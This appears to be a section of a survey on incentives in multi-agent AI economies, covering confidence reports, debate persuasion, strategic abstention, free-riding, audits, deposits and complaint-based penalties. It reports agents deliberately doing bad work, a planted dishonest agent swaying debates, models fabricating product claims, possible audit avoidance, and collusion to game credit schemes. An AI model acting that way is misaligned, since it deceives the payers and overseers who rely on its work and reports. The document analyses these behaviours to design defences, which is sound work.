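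Agents that report confidence in their own work can also profit by deliberately doing the work badly. Under the Brier rule, an agent that honestly reports 0.6 expects 0.76 credits, while one that submits an answer it knows is wrong and reports 0 earns a guaranteed full credit. The operator can prevent this by adding a separate reward for correct answers. If an agent's honest confidence is $p$, honest work has the higher expected pay when the reward is greater than $1-p$, so one extra credit per correct answer is enough whatever the agent believes. The reward doesn't distort the report, because the agent gets it for a correct answer regardless of the confidence it states.

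### Persuasion in debates

Agents can also use confidence to persuade other agents, even where nobody pays for it. In a multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The group's answer is usually the majority's final choice. A principal might want to control that answer if money or the acceptance of its own work depends on it.

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, tested how one dishonest agent affects a group debate. Over three rounds, three agents debated questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The researchers gave one agent a wrong answer, told it to convince the others, and reminded it after each round to keep to that answer. The group's accuracy fell by 10% to almost 40%.

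Some of this loss has nothing to do with persuasion, because the dishonest agent also has one of the three votes. The change between the first and last rounds is a better measure of its influence, since its vote counts in both. This table gives the change in the majority's accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | Misconceptions | General knowledge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
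| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |

GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, was the only one that did not consistently lose accuracy. Its agents also agreed with the dishonest member less often as the debate went on. All five models are now old, so the effect may differ in size for current ones.

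When Amayuelas and colleagues extended the debate on questions about misconceptions to nine rounds, agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Groups of up to six agents were more accurate overall than smaller ones, but their accuracy dropped by a similar proportion from round to round. A warning that one member might be dishonest helped most models but not all. The attack became stronger when the dishonest agent wrote several arguments and used the one that another model ranked most convincing, with GPT-3.5's loss on misconceptions growing from 25.6 to 32.4 points.

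The table suggests a simple defence: collecting each agent's answer before it sees any others, and counting those votes as well. With a dishonest member present, the first vote was more accurate than the last in 18 of the 20 cases. Relying on the first vote alone would lose whatever honest agents gain from discussion, so the operator might use it mainly as a warning, and check the work more carefully when the debate changes the answer.

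An agent can have too much influence without being dishonest. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* counts how often each of three models cited another's reasoning when it changed its verdict. Qwen-VL cited Grok-4.20-Fast for 324 changes. Grok was among the less accurate of the three and revised its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases. The counts rely on the models' own explanations for the changes, but they don't support the idea that the most influential agent is the most likely to be right.

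Models built to reason at length before they answer seem harder to mislead. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that they hold on to their initial beliefs more firmly than other models do, but also that they become much more persuasive when other agents can read their reasoning. An operator that makes agents publish their reasoning for others to check may therefore help a dishonest agent win arguments. The operator could instead show the reasoning to the verifier and only the answers to the other agents.

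The verifier can be misled too. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one agent gives a true answer, another argues forcefully for a false one, and the same model acts as judge. The paper's measure gives more weight to a wrong verdict when the judge is confident in it. That weighting suits an economy that sends doubtful verdicts for a second check, because a confidently wrong verdict would never trigger one.

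### Weighting agents by their record

If an agent can talk its way to influence, the operator could base influence on past results instead. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a credibility score and combine the agents' answers with more weight on credible ones. After each question, a judge model gives the group's answer a reward $r$ between −1 and 1 and estimates each agent's share $c$ of the contribution to it. The agent's credibility $C$ then changes to

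$$C_{\text{new}} = C_{\text{old}}\,(1 + 0.1 \cdot c \cdot r)$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues keep contribution separate from credibility so that persuasion can count against an agent. An agent that convinces the group of a wrong answer takes a larger share of the penalty because it contributed more to that answer. For example, an agent with a credibility of 0.5 and a 40% share of the contribution drops to 0.48 after a completely wrong answer and rises to 0.52 after a completely right one.

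In the main test, three of the five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors, so the honest agents were in the minority. Six randomly chosen links determined who could talk to whom for each question. The agents used small open models, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the gain in points over the same group without credibility scores:

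| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mathematics and statistics (MMLU) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.5 (+8) | 35.5 (+15) | 40.0 (+7) | 52.0 (+51) |
| Mistral 7B | 12.0 (+6) | 21.0 (+9) | 11.5 (+5.5) | 86.0 (+14) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.5 (+10.5) | 43.0 (+25.5) | 65.0 (+9) | 59.0 (+17) |

The gain of 51 points implies that the group without credibility scores got only 1% of the research questions right, which looks more like a fault in the comparison than a success of the defence. When the agents talked in a chain ordered by credibility, Mistral did 7 points worse on these questions with the scores than without them. The other gains are moderate but fairly consistent. On the MMLU questions, groups with the scores stayed at about 31% accuracy with one to four dishonest agents, while groups without them never exceeded 24%.

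Simple majority voting beat credibility scoring on GSM8K, although most of the voters were supposed to be dishonest. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the dishonest agents sometimes switched to the correct answer during the discussion. They were therefore weaker opponents than a principal with money at stake, or than the agent in the debate experiment, whose instructions kept it from changing its wrong answer.

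The scores also change slowly. An agent with a 40% share would have to help cause 17 completely wrong answers before its credibility fell from 0.5 to 0.25. It could then whitewash its record by opening a new account, if new accounts start at 0.5. An agent could also build a good record and exploit it on the questions that matter most. The tests used fixed teams, so they don't show how the method copes with either attack.

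Credibility scoring depends heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54% for the group that had done best. Even GPT-4o mini judged code poorly. On 50 programming tasks, a single Llama agent solved 32% before any discussion, while the group with credibility scores solved at most 16%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge good enough to fix this might do better by solving the tasks itself.

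## Strategic abstention and withheld effort

Strategic abstention means declining a task because doing so raises the agent's reward or improves its record. An agent that overstates its confidence, by contrast, is usually trying to win work.

Payers often want agents to decline. A wrong legal opinion can do more damage than no opinion, and the auction for speaking described earlier saves money because agents with little to add stay silent. Abstention is honest when the agent declines because an attempt would probably leave the payer worse off, and strategic when the payer would have wanted the attempt. Withheld effort means taking part in a job but leaving the work to others.

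### When declining pays

Suppose an operator offers an agent 60 easy tasks, which it gets right 95% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which it gets right 50% of the time. If the agent attempts all of them, it can expect to get 57 easy tasks and 20 hard ones right, for an accuracy of 77%. If it attempts only the easy tasks, its expected accuracy is 95%. Buyers who compare agents by accuracy will prefer an agent that skips the hard tasks, even though it can expect to solve 20 fewer tasks overall.

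An agent's incentive to decline tasks grows as its record improves. If it has $R$ right answers from $N$ attempts, attempting another task with a chance $p$ of success changes its expected accuracy to $(R+p)/(N+1)$. This is higher than $R/N$ only if $p > R/N$, so an agent that cares only about accuracy should decline any task whose chance of success is below its current accuracy. Declining these tasks keeps its accuracy high, and it ends up attempting only its surest tasks.

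Penalties can have a similar effect. If a right answer earns 1 credit, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ credits and declining earns nothing, an attempt is worth $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average. This is positive only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 2 credits, the threshold is two thirds. The agent gains 0.85 credits on an average easy task and loses 0.5 on a hard one, so it earns 51 credits by attempting only the easy tasks and 31 by attempting everything. The payer loses the 20 hard tasks that the agent could have solved.

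The payer also avoids 20 wrong answers. If each would have cost it 2 credits, the penalty is correct and the refusals are honest. But if a right answer is worth 1 credit to the payer and a test suite can reject a wrong one for 0.1 credits, the payer would want an attempt whenever the chance of success is above 9%. The agent declines any task where that chance is below 67%, so the payer loses the useful attempts between 9% and 67%.

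These figures are calculated from the payout formula, not measured in tests with real agents, and they assume that an agent knows its own chances of success. An agent that gets the hard tasks right half the time but believes it will succeed 80% of the time would attempt them all and lose 20 credits.

### Scores that reward guessing

Removing the penalty for wrong answers creates the opposite problem by encouraging guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines benchmarks that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. If two models have the same knowledge but only one abstains when uncertain, the other gets the higher score.

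Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rank it below an answer that contains invented facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of most current evaluations. Kalai and colleagues argue that optimising models for such tests teaches them to bluff. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

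An agent economy that pays for accepted work and ignores everything else uses nearly the same rule. The main difference is that each attempt costs the agent $k$ credits, which raises the threshold to $(\lambda+k)/(1+\lambda)$. An agent that spends 0.3 credits per attempt and faces no penalty will therefore guess whenever it has more than a 30% chance of acceptance. As computation gets cheaper, verifiers can expect more bad guesses.

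Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target $t$ to each question, with instructions to answer only if the model is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. This is the threshold formula solved for the penalty. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%. (The paper gives 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) The agent only has to decide whether to answer, and doesn't have to report a probability as some scoring rules require.

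Ideally, the penalty for a mistake would match the harm it does, but a benchmark designer cannot know that harm for every use. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model will do best under some penalties and a bold one under others. Stating the penalty in the instructions lets one model adapt and do best under all of them. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing whether a model adapts by comparing its accuracy and error rates under different stated penalties. They did not run this test, and they leave open whether current models would pass it.

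A payer that knows a wrong answer costs it 0.5 credits can charge the agent that amount and state a target of one third. The agent in the example then expects 0.25 credits from each hard task, so it attempts them all. The payer can also vary the target to look for strategic abstention. If an agent gets half of a certain kind of task right but declines such tasks even at a target of 10%, uncertainty is unlikely to be the reason. The agent may be protecting its record, or the task may cost too much to attempt.

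### Scoring accuracy together with coverage

A confidence target doesn't help if buyers still choose agents by accuracy alone. The operator can also measure coverage, the share of offered tasks that an agent attempts, which is 60% if the agent attempts only the easy tasks. The choice of score decides which policy looks better:

| Score | Easy tasks only | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on attempted tasks | 95% | 77% |
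| Accuracy multiplied by coverage | 57% | 77% |
| Net credits with a penalty of 2 | 51 | 31 |
| Net credits with a penalty of 0.5 | 55.5 | 65.5 |

Accuracy multiplied by coverage is the share of all offered tasks that the agent got right. Kalai and colleagues criticise this benchmark score, which rewards an agent for guessing even when the guess has only a 1% chance of being right. Net credits avoid both faults if the penalty reflects the cost of a mistake. An operator whose buyers lose different amounts from a mistake could publish accuracy and coverage separately and let each buyer weigh them.

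A minimum coverage rule is simpler, but it only limits the problem. If the operator requires 80%, the agent adds 20 hard tasks to the 60 easy ones and reports an accuracy of 84%. The rule also penalises specialists, since an agent that checks proofs should decline translation jobs. The operator could count only tasks in the agent's declared field, but the agent would then have a reason to declare a narrow field. A principal could also raise its agent's coverage and accuracy by sending it easy tasks, or lower a rival agent's by sending the rival impossible ones.

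### Assigning tasks instead of letting agents choose

If the operator assigns tasks at random, agents can't select the easy ones, and their records become comparable. But an agent that must accept a task can still do it badly. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task costs 0.6 credits of computation and has an even chance of earning 1 credit. The agent would lose 0.1 credits on average by trying, so it submits filler instead. Random assignment has then replaced abstention with withheld effort, and the payer also has to check the filler. Agents that can't find the answer still need a way to report that, and a dishonest agent can use the same option.

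The operator could assign each agent a sample of tasks, calculate the agent's public record from those tasks alone, and let the agent choose the rest of its work. In the example, the expected accuracy on the sample is 77% whatever the agent does elsewhere. However, a sample of ten tasks has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and reducing this to 5 takes about 70 tasks, which is a lot for a newcomer. The sampled tasks must also look like ordinary work, or agents will make an effort only when it affects their record.

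### Paying more for hard tasks

Higher pay also makes hard tasks worth attempting. If a right answer earns $a$ credits and a wrong one costs $\lambda$, the agent should attempt a task only when its chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(a+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 2 credits, a task with a 50% chance of success is worth attempting if a right answer pays more than 2 credits. If the chance is 25%, a right answer must pay more than 6.

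The operator has to know which tasks are hard, but the agents often have the best information. If the operator raises the price whenever agents decline a task, they can all decline and wait for a higher price. As with price-fixing, each agent has a reason to take the job before the others do, so collective refusal works best when few agents can do the work or when one principal controls most of them. The operator could instead estimate difficulty from the results of randomly assigned tasks, which don't depend on which tasks agents decline.

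### A fee for declining

If declining costs $f$ credits, the threshold falls to $(\lambda-f)/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 2, a fee of 0.5 lowers it from two thirds to one half, and any larger fee makes the agent attempt the hard tasks. A fee of 2 lowers the threshold to zero because declining then costs as much as being wrong, so the agent should guess every time, as it does on the benchmarks.

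The fee takes money from honest agents too. At 0.5 credits, the agent in the example loses an average of half a credit on each hard task, whether it tries or declines, so its income falls from 51 credits to 31. If the operator instead cut the penalty from 2 to 1 and charged no fee, the threshold would also be one half but the agent would earn 54. A fee therefore makes sense mainly when the operator needs the higher penalty to deter cheating. It also works only on agents that have committed to receiving offers, because others can avoid it by leaving.

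### Free-riding on a team

Agents are most tempted to withhold effort when a team shares its reward. Suppose four agents split the value of a joint result equally, and each can spend 1 credit on computation to add 2 credits of value. The team gains 1 credit overall, but the agent that does the work gets back only 0.5 credits, so each agent does better by letting the others work. If they all reason this way, nobody works. Economists call this a public goods game.

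Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, try to change these incentives with a system called MAC-SPGG, in which language models work on a task one after another. Each agent sees either the previous agent's output or all the earlier ones, and the last agent's output is the team's answer. An evaluator gives each output a quality score $c_i$, and the task succeeds if the final score $C$ reaches a threshold $B$. With $n$ agents, agent $i$ receives

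$$R_i = -\ell_i + \frac{\rho}{n}\,C - P\cdot\mathbf{1}[C<B] + \gamma\,\frac{c_i}{B}\,C$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the agent's cost, $\rho C/n$ is its share of the team's reward, and $P$ is a penalty on every agent if the task fails. The last term is a bonus that grows with both the agent's score and the team's.

Liang and colleagues claim that when $\rho$, $P$ and $\gamma$ are large enough, the game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that no agent would gain by abandoning at any stage. In this equilibrium, every agent contributes and the task succeeds.

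The result depends heavily on its conditions, one of which is that $\rho$ must exceed $n$ times the highest marginal cost of quality. In the example with four agents, each unit of work costs 1 credit, so each unit would have to add more than 4 credits of value instead of 2. The agent's own quarter of that value would then cover its cost, and it would have little reason to free-ride even without the bonus.

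The theorem also assumes that every output has a positive score, because language models don't return an empty answer when prompted. An earlier version of the paper, *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that the agents must contribute, whereas a rational human may make no effort. But in an open economy, a principal can program its agent to return nothing, or to pass off a few words from a cheap model as a contribution.

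The earlier version includes a proof that all agents contribute as much as they can, followed by a numerical example in which three agents contribute 0.267, 1 and 1. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It allows contributions of zero, and its penalty is 0.5 when the stated formula requires more than 2.1. It does show the first agent holding back when those conditions fail. The proof also treats the team's result as the sum of all contributions, although in the actual system the result is the last agent's output.

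An agent could exploit the bonus by copying, because the bonus depends on the quality of the agent's output, not on how much it improved what it received. If one agent produces a solution that scores 0.9, the next can repeat it with almost no effort and also score 0.9. The theorem rules this out by assuming that better output always takes more effort to produce.

Liang and colleagues trained teams of three small models. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, teams scored 93% to 96% with the mechanism and 74% to 79% without it. On the MMLU knowledge test, they scored 72% to 80% with it and 68% to 72% without it. However, Qwen3-8B, one of the models in these teams, scored 92% on GSM8K alone when given a few worked examples. Much of the gain on GSM8K may therefore come from recovering accuracy that the models lost by working as a team.

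None of the main experiments includes an agent that tries to collect its reward without working. The closest evidence comes from changing the order of the models, one of which was much weaker than the others. The team scored 61% to 72% on GSM8K when the weak model went last and 90% to 96% when it went first or second. An agent that withheld effort would be easy to notice in the last position, but earlier in the order it might barely affect the result, because stronger agents could repair or ignore its work.

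### Credit for what an agent changes

Paying agents for their marginal contribution should expose early free-riders. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, use this idea to train pairs of models. One model, the Thinker, writes out some reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer each problem without the Thinker's help. The Thinker's credit is the score of the joint answer minus the score of the solo answer:

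| Joint answer | Solo answer | Thinker's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 |

A Thinker that writes filler should therefore get about zero credit, whereas under a shared reward it would get the full reward whenever the Solver answered correctly. CCPO rescales its credits before using them to adjust the model.

The Solver can't receive credit in the same way, because removing it would leave no answer. Its reward is a weighted average of its joint and solo results. The joint result counts more if the Thinker has usually been helpful, which gives the Solver a reason to use good advice and keep working when the advice is bad.

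Li and colleagues compared CCPO with a shared reward on sets of mathematics problems. Across four models, CCPO was more accurate in 13 of 18 comparisons. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it gained between 1 and 2.2 percentage points. Results on smaller sets varied widely, and on one set they ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. When OLMo 3 7B was trained with a different algorithm, CCPO scored 84.4% on MATH500, compared with 87.0% for a shared reward. The evidence that CCPO improves accuracy is modest, because each figure comes from a single run and CCPO used extra computation for the solo answers.

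Another test shows how much the choice of payout could matter. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker after training, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 53.4% to 52.0% with Llama 3.1 8B. With the two other models tested, it fell by 1.6 and 4.6 points. If each right answer paid 1 credit, an equal split in the Llama case would give the Thinker 26.7 credits per hundred problems, although its marginal contribution was worth only 1.4.

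The paper also tests SEPO, a method that requires less computation, in which the agents rate themselves and each other. These ratings determine how the agents share credit for a right answer or blame for a wrong one. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, and the ratings can shift an agent's reward by at most 0.2, which limits what it can gain by lying. An agent can still claim a large role in answers it expects to be right and a small one in the rest, and Li and colleagues warn that such ratings may be exploitable.

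Li and colleagues leave unreliable and adversarial partners to future work, so neither CCPO nor MAC-SPGG was tested in these experiments against an agent that tries to game it. CCPO is clearly vulnerable because the Thinker's credit depends on how well the Solver does alone. Suppose a payer paid agents according to their unscaled credits, and the Solver could answer a question correctly without help. The Thinker should earn nothing, but it earns 1 credit if the Solver deliberately fails its solo attempt. When the Solver's solo and joint results count equally, the Solver loses 0.5 credits by failing, so the pair gains 0.5 overall. As with other collusion, this is easiest when both agents have the same principal. The payer could run the solo test on a Solver with a different principal, but that would measure how much the Thinker helps a different agent.

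## Audits, deposits and penalties

An operator that can't check every contribution thoroughly can audit a sample and require each agent to put up a deposit, which the agent loses if it fails an audit. Blockchain projects call this penalty "slashing". Penalties can lead honest agents to decline hard tasks, so the operator needs to know how large a deposit has to be to deter cheating.

### The deterrence condition

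Suppose cheating on a job earns an agent $g$ credits more than honest work if it goes unnoticed, and costs the agent its deposit $S$ if an audit exposes it. If the probability of detection is $q$, the agent expects to gain $(1-q)g$ and lose $qS$. Cheating therefore doesn't pay when

$$qS \geq (1-q)\,g, \quad \text{or} \quad S \geq \frac{1-q}{q}\,g$$

Suppose cheating on a job gains 10 credits and the operator audits 5% of jobs. If an audit always detects cheating, the deposit must be at least 190 credits. If audits detect only 40% of the cheating they examine, the probability of catching a cheat, $q$, falls to 0.02 and the minimum deposit rises to 490 credits. The operator could instead audit 12.5% of jobs and keep the deposit at 190.

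The formula assumes that an agent gains nothing from cheating if an audit exposes it. But an agent that saved computation by submitting filler keeps that saving even if it is caught. If it keeps the whole gain, the deposit must be $g/q$, or 200 credits instead of 190.

### Audits that make mistakes

Audits can also fail good work. This costs honest agents money and weakens deterrence, because an agent that might lose its deposit anyway has less to gain from honesty. If an honest agent loses its deposit with probability $h$ on each job, the condition becomes

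$$S \geq \frac{(1-q)\,g}{q-h}$$

and the agent's expected loss is $hS$ per job.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports error rates for a language model that audits records of agents' actions. It flagged 81.5% of unsafe records and 11.8% of safe ones. A cheaper version, which calls the model only when certain rules are triggered, flagged 72.8% and 5.9% after tuning, and used less than a third of the tokens. These rates are for unsafe behaviour and may differ for bad work, but they show what audit errors could cost. With a gain of 10 credits and audits of 5% of jobs, the formula gives:

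| Cheats the audit recognises | Honest work it wrongly fails | Deposit needed | Honest agent's expected loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 190 | 0 |
| 40% | 0% | 490 | 0 |
| 81.5% | 11.8% | 275 | 1.62 |
| 72.8% | 5.9% | 288 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 11.8% | 695 | 4.10 |

Auditing more often does little for honest agents, because they lose smaller deposits more frequently. If the auditor in the third row checks 20% of jobs, the deposit falls to 60 credits, but the expected loss only falls to 1.42. Honest agents benefit much more if the operator takes a deposit only after two independent audits fail the work. The deposit in the third row then rises to 297 credits, but the expected loss falls to 0.21. If both audits are runs of the same model, they would probably share many mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

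A deposit cannot deter cheating if the cheat's work fails audits no more often than honest work does. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) proves this for any system that records only a pass or a fail. The problem is most serious when audits sample the outputs of AI models, because a cheaper model can produce text that looks like the promised model's.

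*EigenAI* (2026) tries to make a model's output exactly reproducible, so that verifiers can re-run a job and compare every byte. Routine audits carry no penalty, but anyone who disputes a result can bring in a committee, which can take the agent's deposit by a two-thirds majority. Re-running the job can show that the agent ran the promised model, but not that the answer was good.

These defences also depend on an honest committee. *AgentCity* (2026) adjusts its minimum deposit for coalitions, because two colluders on a panel of three can approve a manipulated result. But a larger deposit barely helps when a coalition controls the vote, because $q$ is then close to zero. *TRUST* (2026) penalises auditors that disagree with the consensus. Suppose an honest auditor earns 1 credit when it agrees, but mistakenly disagrees in 10% of audits, with a 50% chance of losing 5 credits each time. It earns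 0.65 credits per audit on average. But an auditor that is right when the majority is wrong faces the same penalty, which discourages it from exposing a colluding majority.

### Agents that leave or cannot pay

A deposit deters cheating only while the operator holds it, so it must stay locked until the audit period ends. A locked deposit also discourages agents from cheating and then abandoning their accounts, because they would lose the deposit.

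Penalties set as a share of an agent's deposit can shrink with each offence. If an agent with a deposit of 200 credits loses half of it each time, it loses 100 credits, then 50, then 25. To counter this, *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) proposes taking a larger share from agents with suspicious audit records. In Qazi's model, an agent has to restore its full deposit before it can work again.

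A deposit of 190 credits may be more than a newcomer has, but a simulation in *AME* (2026) suggests that smaller deposits can fail badly. With 10% of work audited, the paper's "safety probability" was about 15% when the deposit was three times the reward and about 96% when it was seven times. The paper also reports a figure above 99.9% for the larger deposit, so the exact level is uncertain.

The operator can make up for a small deposit by paying agents in good standing more than agents on probation. In Qazi's example, deterrence requires a penalty of 20 credits, but deposits cannot exceed 10. An agent spends 10 credits per period on honest work and could earn 2 elsewhere. The operator pays 13.5 credits during probation and about 24 in good standing, so an agent that fails an audit loses its deposit and 10.5 credits in later pay. Average pay is about 23.5 credits, but by the same formulas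 it would be 15 if agents could afford deposits of 20.

Lower pay on probation also gives agents a reason to open a new account in good standing. Qazi assumes that each machine can have only one identity, which may be realistic for a wireless hotspot but not for software that anyone can copy.

### How often to audit, and what to audit

If a caught agent keeps its gain, the simple formula implies that a 5% chance of losing 200 credits and a 20% chance of losing 50 deter equally well. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds when training a small language model with a reward model it can fool. They audited some of its rewards at random, replacing each with a more reliable score and fining the model for any excess over that score. They kept the expected fine the same at every audit rate.

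Frequent audits with smaller fines worked better than rare audits with huge ones. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 66.6% of comparisons without audits, 67.2% with audits of 2% of answers and 71.4% with audits of 20%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to rare, huge fines destabilising training. That instability wouldn't affect an agent with fixed weights that is paid in credits, so the result is only indirect evidence for an agent economy. Frequent audits would still have the advantage of requiring smaller deposits in such an economy.

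Wang and colleagues also tried auditing the most suspicious answers, which they identified by comparing two reward models. This method raised the preference rate to 73.1%, but it audited 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%, and each audit helped about as much as a random one. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which may mean the model was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random auditing was not statistically clear.

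Targeting is riskier when it depends on what the agent reports. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), an agent reports how much each factor influenced its answer, and the factors it rates as more influential are more likely to be audited. A simulated agent that maximised its score reported 36.9% of the factors as having no influence. It reported every factor truthfully when audits ignored its reports, and about 98% of them when the rule kept a 10% floor that didn't depend on the reports. Real language models adapted much less unless they could see the reward tables. An operator can therefore target some audits, but it should select others at random, regardless of what agents report.

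### The verifier's dilemma

An operator that audits 5% of jobs at 20 credits per audit spends an average of 1 credit per job. It might prefer to pay independent verifiers for each cheat they catch. This creates the verifier's dilemma, in which verifiers lose their income if they succeed in deterring cheats.

*opML* (2024), a design for running AI models with blockchain checks, explains it as a game. Suppose checking a job costs a verifier $c$, catching a cheat earns $R$, and an undetected cheat costs the verifier $L$. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of jobs with cheating is above

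$$\frac{c}{R+L}$$

If these values are 1, 15 and 5 credits, the threshold is 5%, so an agent that cheats on 4% of its jobs will never face a check. But if verifiers never check, agents have an incentive to cheat more, which makes checking profitable again.

*It Takes Two* (2024) proves that when verifiers give yes-or-no reports, no payment scheme has a stable outcome in which agents and verifiers are both always honest. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) finds the same problem in checks on model training, because if the reward for catching a cheat is capped, it becomes too small to make checking worthwhile once cheating is rare enough. Challengers will stop looking for wrong results if there are none to find, which weakens the argument in *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) that agents have no reason to cheat because challengers can profit from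 exposing wrong results.

Raising the agent's deposit doesn't solve the dilemma by itself. In the *opML* game, agents cheat at the rate where verifiers break even on checking, and a larger deposit changes that rate only if it changes what verifiers earn. Otherwise, verifiers check less and agents cheat as often as before. *EigenAI* gives part of the lost deposit to challengers and verifiers, which makes checking more rewarding but also lets them profit from marking honest work as failed.

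If the operator pays for every check regardless of the result, a verifier can skip the work and approve everything. To prevent this, the operator can plant jobs with known faults and penalise verifiers that miss them. *It Takes Two* instead uses peer prediction, which is vulnerable to collusion between verifiers.

### Penalties based on complaints

In some markets, nobody can check whether claims are true. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a marketplace where language models write product listings and the operator sees only buyers' complaints. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, even when instructed to be honest.

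Their penalty, called CARP, reduces a seller's reputation $r$, which runs from 0 to 1 and affects its sales, by

$$c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\, D-\tau)$$

where $D$ is the complaint rate and $c$ sets the overall strength. The threshold $\tau$ forgives the complaints that honest sellers get from buyers who complain by mistake. It was about 7.5% in the experiments. The slope $\lambda$ was about 3.6, so the most trusted seller loses 4.6 times as much reputation as one with none for the same complaint rate. The reason for this is that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each complaint against them probably reflects more deception.

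Yang and colleagues tested CARP in simulated markets of 30 sellers, based on real product catalogues. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP and 89% to 96% under the other penalties.

The penalty alone barely changed what the agents wrote. They became more honest only with a second component, SPARC, which adds a note to an agent's prompt after its reputation falls. The note identifies the latest change to the agent's listing as the cause and includes an instruction to reverse it. When later prompts also included a reminder, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had fabricated the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. An unrelated note of similar length had almost no effect. Explaining in every prompt that false claims would reduce sales left fabrication near 50%.

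The deterrence condition assumes that agents work out which choice pays best, but these agents didn't do so without help. In an open economy, the principal writes the prompt and could leave the note out. CARP would still protect some buyers by reducing the sales of sellers with many complaints.

A seller could also try to keep complaints against it just below the forgiveness threshold. Language models told to do this fabricated too much and lost their reputation, but still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A seller that calculated perfectly would mislead only 2.3% of buyers, or 8.8% if buyers noticed deception less often.

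The experiments leave out rivals that file false complaints and sellers that collude. An attacker with many buyer accounts could push an honest seller over the threshold. The operator also has to estimate the threshold from sellers with few complaints, which works only if enough of them are nearly honest. This is doubtful when most listings contain invented features before the penalty takes effect.

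### Keeping agents away from their own evaluation

If a language model uses an agent's advice to make a decision and then judges how much the advice was worth, the advice could influence the agent's pay. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes letting an agent's report influence the payer's decision but not the evaluation that determines the agent's pay. For example, a company might use an agent's plan to move its software to a new system, then base payment on hidden tests that the agent could not write or summarise.

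The separation doesn't have to be perfect. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest amount by which honest advice outearns dishonest advice under independent evaluation, and $D$ the most an agent could gain outside its payment by steering the decision. Let $L$ be the range of possible payments. The leakage $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the actual and the independent evaluation in the probability of any result. Honest advice is the best choice if

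$$\gamma > D + 2L\varepsilon$$

The factor of 2 appears because leakage can lower the payment for honest advice and raise it for dishonest advice. It also covers the case where an agent flatters a biased evaluator without changing the evaluator's standards.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 3 credits, $D$ is 1 and $L$ is 10. The operator can raise all the payments in proportion or use the independent evaluation for a random share of jobs:

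| Leakage $\varepsilon$ | Is honesty guaranteed? | Pay increase needed | Share of jobs to evaluate independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Yes | None | None |
| 0.12 | No | More than two thirds | More than 17% |
| 0.20 | No | No increase is enough | More than 50% |

Higher pay can outweigh an agent's outside interest in the decision, but it also raises the reward for manipulating the evaluator. In the last row, the second effect is always larger. The same reasoning suggests that a larger deposit can't make up for an auditor that agents control. Random independent evaluation reduces the leakage, as long as an agent's report can't affect its chance of being selected.

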